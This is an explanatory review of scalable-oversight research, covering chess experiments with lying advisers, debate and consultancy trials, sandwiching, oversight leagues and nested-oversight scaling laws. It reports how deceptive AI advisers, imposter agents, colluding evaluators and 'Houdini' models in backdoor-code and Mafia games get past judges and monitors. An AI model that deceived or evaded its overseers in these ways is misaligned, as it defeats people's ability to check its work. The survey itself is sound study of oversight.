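Zane listed the trouble with notation and the short time limit among the flaws of the second game. A reader objected that the experiment should measure exactly these problems, because people supervising a far more capable system will also misunderstand what is happening and make elementary mistakes. On this view, the advisers' job includes anticipating such mistakes. Honest advisers could have paused the game to teach Max the notation, and if they held back because they feared he wouldn't trust them, that would also be a useful finding.

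Another reader replied that someone who keeps confusing the squares would lose even with three honest advisers. He compared this to giving his grandmother a difficult programming task, and said that nobody would assign her to align an AI. The first reader answered that people today may understand how to align a superintelligence about as well as she understands programming. Zane agreed that the short time limit was part of the design, but still thought the confusion about notation was a poor model of the real problem, because the people in charge would at least know what they wanted to achieve.

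Both sides have a point, but they are partly answering different questions. Max's loss is relevant to whether a confused person can succeed with a mix of honest and lying advisers. It is much less useful for judging how much harm the liars did, because nobody knows how he would have done with three honest advisers. A few games of that kind would have separated the effect of the lies from the effect of his confusion.

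### Arguments over a single position

In *AI debate*, Richard Willis tried a quicker test. He invited readers, ideally with FIDE ratings below 1500, to choose a move in each of two positions after reading arguments from two imaginary AIs. He wrote the arguments for both sides.

In the first position, the readers got a fixed written debate. One side recommended moving the queen to a new square and the other recommended exchanging queens. The first side was right, but both moves were reasonable. Three of the five readers who stated a preference chose the exchange, including the two strongest, who were rated 2100 on the US federation's scale and 1900 on Chess.com.

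The honest side lost some of these readers through its own arguments. The strongest reader dismissed its case against the exchange as nonsense, though Willis said it reflected his real opinion. A reader who rated himself at about 1450 first favoured the honest side, then changed his mind because its main line was too long to verify and looked deceptive. One of the readers who answered correctly did so mainly by guessing that an engine had suggested the less natural move. A weak judge could learn little from arguments over long variations, but Willis saw no obvious alternative, because both sides could have argued equally well from general principles.

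In the second position, readers could question the AIs. The honest AI's move left White about two pawns ahead, while the deceptive AI's left White about two pawns behind. One reader asked both AIs about several continuations and bluffed that he would ignore them both, to see how they would respond. He then sided with the deceptive AI with 75% confidence, and thought more time might have raised his confidence to about 85%.

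Most of the reader's questions were about a knight move for Black, but the move that defeated the deceptive AI's plan was a pawn capture. The deceptive AI had already given a false reason why the capture didn't work, and the reader accepted it without ever asking the honest AI about it. Even with an engine's analysis, he couldn't see why Black was winning six moves later. He concluded that he had been far too confident.

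The second exchange lacked the main safeguard of debate because the AIs answered only the reader's questions and couldn't respond to each other. The honest AI couldn't point out the false claim, so the reader had to find the flaw by asking the right question, which left them doing the whole check alone.

### An imposter among language models

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which language models filled all the roles. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess as a team against Stockfish at 2200 Elo. On each turn, a full-strength engine gave them four possible moves, ranging from best to worst, without their rankings. Each agent analysed one move, read the others' analyses and recommended a move, and then they voted.

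In some games, one agent per turn was an imposter that argued for a weak move. Le Mercier and colleagues used a basic imposter and a more persuasive one. They also tried replacing one agent with an honest but weak player, and warning the team that one member might be an imposter. The table gives the median evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn, at the end of 20 games for each combination. A single agent playing alone scored 0.

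| Team | No warning | Warned of a possible imposter |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | +46.5 |
| Three, with a weak but honest player | +91 | +64 |
| Three, with the basic imposter | −116 | +72 |
| Three, with the persuasive imposter | −284.5 | +145 |

Deception did far more damage than incompetence. The persuasive imposter set the team back by almost five pawns, while the weak but honest member set it back by about one. Le Mercier and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in overall performance between the team with the weak but honest member and the normal team.

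Warning the agents helped a lot when there was an imposter but did harm when there wasn't. Agents treated a possible imposter as a certain one and accused honest colleagues, and some accused themselves. If we treat the medians as averages, the warning loses a team 151.5 points without an imposter and gains it 429.5 against the persuasive one. The warning would then be worth giving when the chance of a persuasive imposter is above about 26%, or when the chance of a basic one is above about 45%. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since a team that expects sabotage should probably take the warning. Oddly, warned teams did better with an imposter than without one. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that suspicious agents work together better when they can agree on whom to blame, but with 20 games per combination, some of the difference may be chance.

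The agents were poor at spotting deception. When Le Mercier and colleagues asked Gemini itself to judge complete discussions, it missed 61% of the imposters. They also trained a small separate model to read the discussions. Showing the team this model's predictions before the vote raised the result against the persuasive imposter from −284.5 to +30.5. Letting the model silently remove a suspect for the rest of the game raised it to +262, about the same as for a team with no imposter. In those games the same agent was the imposter throughout, so one correct detection was enough.

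The reports had a harmful side effect when everyone was honest. They usually showed, correctly, that no agent looked suspicious, but some agents took this as proof that the majority was competent. Agents who had backed the best move against the majority gave in 85% of the time after a report, compared with 31% without one. An evaluator could likewise mistake evidence that an adviser is honest for evidence that the adviser is right.

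The experiment had no weak human judge, and the capability gap was small because the imposter was the same model as its victims. It also had three honest participants for each dishonest one, while players in Deception Chess had one honest adviser for every two dishonest ones.

### What a proper trial would need

With one win and one loss, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 99% even if the two Deception Chess games had been repetitions of the same test. But the players, advisers and opponents all differed. The wider gap may have caused the second result, but so may the notation, the clock or luck. Zane later acknowledged that he never organised more than two games.

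A trial would need players with known ratings who play the same opponents with and without advice. Suppose a player wins 10% of games alone and 25% with one honest adviser and two liars. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 100 games in each condition. If each game takes four people two and a half hours, the advised games alone would take 1,000 person-hours. Games with three honest advisers would show how much of any loss came from confusion, and repeating the trial with stronger advisers would show whether the benefit shrinks as the capability gap grows.

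The choice of opponent matters too. Ordinary chess programs don't set traps for people, and a program that blunders early, as Komodo did, leaves a dishonest adviser no time to mislead the player. One reader proposed using an opponent weaker than the player. A loss would then be strong evidence that bad advice had caused it, though a win would prove little.

Testing players on single positions would take much less time than whole games. The organisers could choose positions where strong players agree on the best move and weak players don't, which would avoid the ambiguity of Willis's first position. The player also couldn't judge advisers by how their earlier suggestions turned out, just as people may be unable to when the consequences of real advice arrive late. Recording the player's own choice before any advice, as Miller and colleagues proposed, would show when the advice changed a decision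 for better or worse.

Another suggestion was to leave deception out at first. A player would receive suggested moves from two honest engines of different strengths, without being told which was stronger, and the organisers would measure how often the player followed the stronger one. A player who can tell an 1800-rated engine from a 2100-rated one may be unable to tell 2700 from 3300, and may side with the weaker engine because its moves look more familiar.

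## Amplified human judgement outside board games

Outside board games, there is usually no final result to show whether a judge was right, so researchers testing amplification mostly use questions whose answers they already know. They put these questions to a judge who is at a disadvantage to the AI, for example one who has not read a text that the AI has read, or who is worse at programming or logic.

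### The sandwiching design

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed this approach from sandwiching, a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In sandwiching, the model's ability at a task lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who can't do the task reliably alone, try to get correct results from the model without any help from the experts. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the results. For instance, an experiment could test whether people with no medical training can get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

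Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version that used multiple-choice questions instead of experts. Participants could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter language model. Some answered specialised exam questions from MMLU. Others had five minutes to answer each question from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
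| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers, estimated | 90% | 94% |

The participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic. They restarted the conversation to see whether an answer would change and asked for quotations they could look up in the story. They still accepted some false claims that sounded confident. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers, even the exam answers with the highest combined confidence were wrong 19% of the time.

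Each row for people is based on only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did better alone than the model did. The design requires this exclusion, but it removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible in real oversight.

Sandwiching cannot show how a method would perform with a system better than every human, because the test needs people who know the right answers and can recognise the model's mistakes. A more capable system might make mistakes that even experts would miss, and the experimenters would then record a failure as a success. A method that fails in these tests probably won't work with stronger systems, but one that succeeds may still fail with them.

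### Judges who haven't read the story

Most tests of debate compare it with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser has to argue for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, using QuALITY questions and human judges who had not read the story. The advisers had read it and could show the judge short extracts that the software marked as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

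Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. In about half of all the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Honest debaters have a strong incentive to present that evidence, but they often used it badly. They missed an important argument or passage in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

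The judges' scores put these accuracy figures in a less flattering light. Judges stated a probability for each answer and received

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

A judge who stopped at once and gave each answer 50% would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, −1.24 in human consultancy and about −1.2 in both formats with GPT-4. By this measure, only the human debates were better than stopping at once, partly because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

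A few months later, AI debaters did much better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy picked the most persuasive. The judges again could not read the story, and each transcript was at most 900 words long.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
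| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the whole story get about 89% of such questions right, so debate made up nearly all of the difference. Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy.

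Both experiments relied on the verified extracts. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent an alternative story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

The judges in these trials also had no prior opinion about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with different beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Consultancy tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right. The gain from debate was much smaller than in Khan and colleagues' trial, but these judges already knew something about the subject, while Khan's began by guessing about a story they hadn't read.

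### Judges who lack skill

A weak chess player judging a strong one sees the same board and lacks only the skill to read it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on this kind of gap as well as on gaps in information. They used three sets of questions about an article hidden from the judge, five on subjects such as mathematics and logic with nothing hidden, and one with images that everyone could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the advisers, and language models of equal or lesser strength stood in for people as judges.

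Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the article was hidden, and giving the judge the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little as a judge and gave Gemini Pro 1.0 no significant gain. The weakest judge and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as strong as the debaters, both did worse with debate than alone.

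A likely reason is that a quotation can settle a dispute about a text hidden from the judge, who only has to read it. In a dispute about a proof, the judge has to follow the reasoning, which is difficult for the same weakness that made help necessary. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that their judges were poorly prepared, since developers train language models to answer questions rather than to judge debates.

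Consultancy is a weak baseline. A judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time, because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real assistants are usually more reliable than that. When Kenton and colleagues counted only the cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, that answer was right for 84% of the questions with nothing hidden from the judge, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 84%.

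But such a judge would be useless for training because it would reward every mistake. The model judges came close to this, and consultants convinced them about as often when wrong as when right. When a second debater had to oppose the chosen answer, the judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Overall accuracy can hide this difference. On the hidden-article questions, the judges were more accurate with the freely choosing consultant than with the debate, even though they accepted more of the consultant's wrong answers.

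### Dividing the cases between people and AI

In debate and consultancy, the judge gives every verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) instead examines which verdicts people should give and which they should leave to a machine. Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either alone.

The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI checker searched the web, selected evidence and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the checker's confidence. They compared every verdict with labels from high-quality human raters.

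The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual paid raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small because people handled only 15% of the cases. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same data, so 89.3% is slightly optimistic, though a range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the checker alone.

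They then gave the raters help from the checker, even though the checker was worse than the raters at these sentences. Nine groups saw different parts of its work. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the checker's verdict was correct, up from 71.3% without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, not significantly different from 61.5% without help.

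Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was correct. But when the verdict was wrong, raters did significantly worse than with no help. This over-reliance cancelled the benefit on these difficult sentences. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, despite warnings that the verdict might be wrong.

One group of raters saw two opposing write-ups, in effect a debate with one turn each. They did no better or worse than unassisted raters, and Jain and colleagues suspect they may have ignored the write-ups. The raters could look things up online, so this is another case where debate added little for judges with access to the evidence.

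Combining the split with evidence-only help brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may account for some of the last two percentage points, because the assisted raters worked later than the unassisted ones and many could have taken part before. In a further round, individual raters reached 82.7% on all the sentences without any help. The evidence no longer improved their results on the hard cases, and seeing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made those results worse. Help that works for a beginner can therefore harm the same person's accuracy weeks or months later, so someone has to keep measuring its effect.

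### A single critique

A critique is simpler than a debate. One model points out faults in an answer, and the evaluator decides whether they are real. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues extended critiques to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that these critics sometimes invented problems. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT did better than individual people but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone, so it amplified the human judge without achieving complementarity.

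Elasky and colleagues tested critics on the kind of gap where debate had given Kenton and colleagues mixed results. A strong model solved programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out an abstract rule from examples. A second copy of the model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and both copies then presented their arguments to a weaker judge model, which could see the whole problem. Neither copy had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong. In the comparison condition, a consultant defended its own solution without a critic.

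The table gives the gain in macro-F1, a score that counts right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, points | Judges who checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
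| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge's instructions were simpler. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving wrong solutions is the most harmful kind of error for training because it rewards bad work.

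Elasky and colleagues think two conditions have to hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of repeating it. Both conditions failed in the last two pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A judge that stops checking when an expert objects closely resembles Jain and colleagues' over-reliant raters.

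Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rounds left 94–99% of the verdicts in the successful pairs unchanged, so a developer could get most of the improvement from one critique at lower cost. However, all the judges were language models, and the problems had answers that a computer could check. Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the verdicts and did not train a model on them.

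### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes these results look less reassuring. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it in writing with a person or an AI. The whole study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

The AI systems changed people's opinions more than any group of humans they competed against did. On a 100-point scale, they led ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

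Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote more and used more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not significant. Professional Go players gained more from studying superhuman programs, though they had years to do it.

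When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, but with so few groups this doesn't prove that making more claims caused the greater persuasion.

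In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

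The participants were giving opinions on policy questions with no correct answer, so the study doesn't measure how well people judge. But with a single persuader and nobody to contradict it, they could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the persuader had lied, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion.

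### Whether persuasive skill favours the truth

Khan and colleagues gave each debater two Elo ratings for persuasiveness, one for arguing for the right answer and one for arguing for the wrong answer. When two copies of the same model debate, the judge's accuracy depends on the difference between these ratings. By the Elo formula, 76% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the debater arguing for the right answer, and 88% to about 350.

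More persuasive debaters therefore help the judge only if the difference between their ratings grows. If both ratings rise by the same amount, accuracy in debate doesn't change. In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy falls towards 50% as the adviser becomes more convincing on both sides, because the judge becomes more likely to believe whatever the adviser argues.

In Khan and colleagues' experiments with model judges, the difference did grow. More persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from arguing for the right answer and made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Michael and colleagues' results with human judges show the same pattern if we treat people as more skilled advisers than GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4 advisers with people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%, but neither change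 is significant on its own.

Kenton and colleagues found weaker support on a wider range of questions. All their debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, but where the judge could see everything, this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Picking the most persuasive of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. The advantage may therefore grow with skill only when debaters can quote from a text hidden from the judge, because better debaters find better quotations and the true side has more of them to find.

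In these experiments, the researchers made debaters more persuasive mostly by choosing a stronger model or selecting among its arguments, not by training it to win. Developers had already trained the models to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for false answers. Further training can remove that disadvantage, as it did for the models that learned to mislead human raters.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results apply most directly to consultancy, because their persuaders faced no opponent. In a debate, an honest AI could produce claims just as quickly as a dishonest one, but the human judge would still have to read them all, and a false claim may take less space to make than to refute. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both limited how much debaters could write. The experiment with the slowed AI suggests that, besides saving time, such limits partly protect the judge,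 though the slowed AI still moved opinions by nearly ten points.

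## Alternatives to amplifying the human evaluator

In debate, critique and the other amplification schemes, a person still gives the verdict, so the results depend on how well people read, check and resist persuasion. Because people are weak players, three other approaches rely on them less. An oversight league trains a machine evaluator against the agent. In nested oversight, people check only the first in a chain of models, and each model that passes then checks a stronger one. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on labels that are partly wrong, in the hope that it learns what the labeller meant.

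### AlphaStar's league

Bricman took the idea of a league from AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Plain self-play is less reliable in StarCraft than in Go because strategies can form a cycle in which each beats the next. An early attack beats a player who invests everything in the economy, that player outgrows one who spends on defence, and the defender survives the early attack. A program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these strategies without improving, because it loses the ability to beat strategies it no longer faces.

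DeepMind therefore kept a league of frozen past versions and trained three kinds of player. The main players had to do well against the whole league. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main players, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the league. An exploiter could be a poor all-round player, like the program that beat KataGo, as long as it exposed a fault. The main players then played against it in training and learned to correct the fault.

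### The signals in an oversight league

Some of the training signals in Bricman's league go to both the agent and the evaluator. The rest go only to the evaluator.

| Signal | Who trains on it | What the player faces |
|---|---|---|
| Present exploitation | Both | The opponent's latest version |
| Past exploitation | Both | A mixture of the opponent's earlier versions |
| Future exploitation | Evaluator | Simulated later versions of the agent |
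| Adversarial examples | Evaluator | Inputs with tiny changes chosen to cause the largest error |
| Contrastive dreaming | Evaluator | Inputs with large changes chosen to get the highest score |

While past exploitation stops the evaluator from forgetting old tricks, future exploitation is meant to stop it from learning defences that the agent can easily get round. For example, if the evaluator is about to start penalising long answers, the developers first simulate the agent's next few updates and might find that it would switch to short answers that are just as misleading. They then adjust the evaluator so it also does well against the simulated agent. Bricman borrowed this from a technique for stabilising generative adversarial networks. Since it involves creating agents more advanced than the current one, he would run the simulation in isolation.

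In contrastive dreaming, which Bricman believed was new, developers deliberately game the evaluator by altering an input until it gets the best possible score, then train the evaluator to reject the result. Bricman modeled the method on DeepDream, a program that can exaggerate whatever an image classifier takes for a dog until the picture no longer looks like anything real.

The two signals based on altered inputs assume that someone knows the right label. This is reasonable for photographs, where a change too small to see doesn't turn a dog into a cat. But moving one pawn by one square can turn a won chess position into a draw, and adding the word "not" can reverse a piece of medical advice. Contrastive dreaming likewise assumes that whatever scores highest after large changes must be bad. That assumption is safe for dreamlike pictures of dogs but less safe for plans or chess moves, where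 an unfamiliar proposal with a very high score might be excellent.

### Collusion and an agent that models its evaluator

Bricman considers whether the agent and evaluator might collude, with the evaluator giving undeserved high scores. He replies that the league is a zero-sum game and that the evaluator's objective also includes accurately predicting what people would find desirable, so inflated scores would count against it.

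This answer works fairly well for players trained only on their league scores. An evaluator that approves bad work loses, and the agent has nothing to offer it in return. The answer doesn't cover two systems that have both acquired some aim outside the league and would accept lower scores to pursue it. The zero-sum rule also has a drawback that Bricman doesn't discuss. If the evaluator always gains from giving the agent low scores, it has an incentive to reject good work as well as bad.

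His reply about an agent that simulates its evaluator is weaker. He says that such an agent must already be the more capable of the two, which counts as "an unambiguous game over", and that the league exists to prevent this. This reply restates the goal and assumes that only a more capable player can model its opponent well enough to beat it. The attack on KataGo is a counterexample. The attacking program needed access and practice, and an oversight league gives the agent plenty of both.

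Developers could use the evaluator only to audit finished agents. Agents would then have less chance to learn the evaluator's blind spots, but the evaluator would no longer help to train better behaviour, which is the purpose of the league.

### Where the evaluator would learn what people want

A reader of Bricman's essay asked whether the scheme merely replaces one system to align with two. Bricman answered that the problem splits into an easier part and a harder one. The easier part is training an agent to satisfy an evaluator that runs on a computer, which developers know how to do. The harder part is training the evaluator, which would learn what people want from a fixed set of good examples supplied by people at the start and a growing set of bad examples produced by the agent.

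In StarCraft, the rules determine who won, so an exploiter's victory always reveals a real fault. In an oversight league, nobody checks whether the agent's latest work is in fact bad. The scheme treats it as a bad example because the agent produced it. With equal numbers of examples from people and from the agent, the best possible evaluator of this kind gives each move the score

score = h / (h + a),

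where h is how often the move appears in the human examples and a is how often the agent makes it. Take AlphaGo's move 37, with its estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human. If an agent played it half the time in that position, the ideal evaluator would score it at 0.0001/0.5001, or 0.02%. It would reject the move because people don't play it. Training would settle only when the agent played as people do.

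An evaluator that judged outcomes instead of behaviour would avoid this problem in Go, because a win is a good outcome however strange the moves were. Bricman allows for such an evaluator. But for most work, people would first have to supply examples of good outcomes, and these would have to cover whatever a much more capable agent might bring about.

Another reader objected that many different standards fit any initial set of examples, and that nothing in the scheme makes the evaluator learn the one people intended. Bricman conceded that he wasn't sure pressure from the agent would push the evaluator all the way to accurate human preferences. He noted that generative adversarial networks learn to produce realistic images without anyone defining realism, but that the images still contain flaws. He also considered letting the evaluator ask people for more good examples during training. That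 would help, but it would bring back the human judge that the league was supposed to replace.

The essay proposing the scheme, which opens Bricman's *Hypothesis Subspace*, a collection of alignment proposals, contains no experiments. Nobody appears to have built the full league since, though someone may have done so without publishing it. The closest thing to a trial is the work on KataGo, which was still vulnerable to a newly trained attacker after nine rounds of alternating attack and defence.

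*Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes a different way to train an automated overseer. Oversight questions, such as whether a model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), are written as computer programs, and the overseer learns to predict some of a program's outputs from the others. Each prediction has a correct answer, which Bricman's evaluator lacks. However, someone must first turn every question into a program, which is hard for a question like "would people want this?"

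### A rating for overseers

In nested oversight, a person checks only the first model in a chain, one slightly stronger than they are. Once that model is trusted, it checks a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often such a chain would succeed.

Engels and colleagues treat each check as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Every language model gets two Elo ratings in each game, one for each role. The researchers then compare these ratings with the model's general ability, using its Chatbot Arena rating as the measure. They accept that this measure is imperfect, since it may partly reflect how pleasing a model's answers are.

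They expect skill at any particular game to have a floor and a ceiling. A toddler loses every game of chess, and a slightly brighter toddler does too. At the other end, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. Between these limits, they assume a straight line:

game rating = floor + α × (general rating − lower threshold).

The slope α is the number of points a player gains in the game for each point of general ability. If α is 0.5 and the lower threshold is 1100, a model with a general rating of 1300 is 100 points above the floor in the game.

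To check this pattern, Engels and colleagues used a version of Nim, a counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent must then move to a number from 17 to 20, which leaves 21 within reach. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 safe. The first player should therefore start with 1, then answer every increase of k with an increase of 5 − k.

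The researchers gave the rules to a range of language models, had each one write a program to play the game, and played the programs against each other. The ratings showed the expected floor, rise and ceiling. Models reached the ceiling when they discovered the winning strategy and could not improve further. Some of the weaker models did not fit the pattern, which may be due to flaws in the Arena ratings.

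Nim is a favorable test because its perfect strategy fits in one sentence. It shows that the curve can have this shape, but gives little idea of where the floor or ceiling is in a game about deception.

### Success rates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues then studied four oversight games, including Debate and Mafia. Debate lasts three rounds, with the debaters as Houdinis and the judge as the Guard. In Mafia, five villagers are the Guards and one secret member of the Mafia is the Houdini. The Mafia player eliminates someone each night, and each day the remaining players talk and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player before too few villagers are left.

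On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges in Debate but no better at winning as debaters, probably because a stronger model strengthens both sides. On one of the three other question sets, neither rating changed much. In Mafia, both roles improved with general ability, and the villagers improved faster. Both trends favour oversight, since the overseer gains more from each extra point of ability than the system it oversees does.

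The estimated success rates are still poor. At a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates assume the best number of steps in the chain, and they fall further as the gap widens.

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other three figures, but it is only 1.7 points better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. A random player almost never wins the other three games. All four figures are also extrapolations. The models' Arena ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, and the calculation assumes that the straight lines continue without reaching a ceiling. The Houdinis were ordinary models that the researchers had told to deceive, so a system that became deceptive through training might do better.

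### When more links help

The theory behind the chain is more informative than these four numbers. The chain works only if every link works, so its chance of success is the product of the links' chances. Adding links makes each one smaller and safer, but also means that more links can fail.

When one point of general ability is worth one point in both roles, the formula of Engels and colleagues comes to

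chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))ⁿ.

Here D is the total gap in general ability, n is the number of links, and A is the advantage an overseer has over an equally capable opponent. The table gives the results for D = 800 points.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 link | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
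| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

A chain of overseers can turn a very unequal contest into one that the overseer usually wins, but only if the game already favours overseers. If it doesn't, extra links make the overseer less likely to win. Nested oversight, like most kinds of amplification, therefore works only if evaluating is easier than generating.

Even the best figure in the table is far below what people expect of dangerous technology. For a four-link chain to hold 99% of the time, each link has to hold about 99.75% of the time. By the Elo formula, every overseer would then need an advantage of about 1,040 points in the oversight game over a system more capable than itself. The chain also has to hold again whenever developers build a stronger system. Engels and colleagues calculate a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to drop to half. With one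 attempt a year and a 10% chance of failure each time, the half-life is about six and a half years.

### A person at the start of the chain

No people played in these experiments, so nobody knows where a human Guard would fall on the curves. This matters because a chain is never more reliable than its first link. If the first model fools a person one time in five, the chain works at most 80% of the time, however good the higher models are.

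The scheme answers Bricman's complaint that people improve too slowly. The person only has to check a model near their own level, and can spend months on it with every tool available. But the multiplication assumes that the links fail independently. If the first model passes by deceiving its overseer, it then oversees the next model and might approve faults that it shares. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies could compound the errors.

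In a nested chain, each overseer takes its standards from the one before it, and people have no say after the first link unless developers add checks later in the chain. Iterated amplification also starts from a person and builds up in small steps, but the person, or a model of them, takes part in every round.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if developers don't improve the supervisor. The hope is that a strong model already knows how to do the task, so poor labels are enough to show it which task to do.

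Whether a student can outperform the supervisor that labels its training data depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. A supervisor that is right only 70% of the time can still produce a far better student if its mistakes have no pattern, because the student then fits the labels best by always giving the true answer. But the student can learn a consistent bias, such as a preference for confident answers, just as a reward model does.

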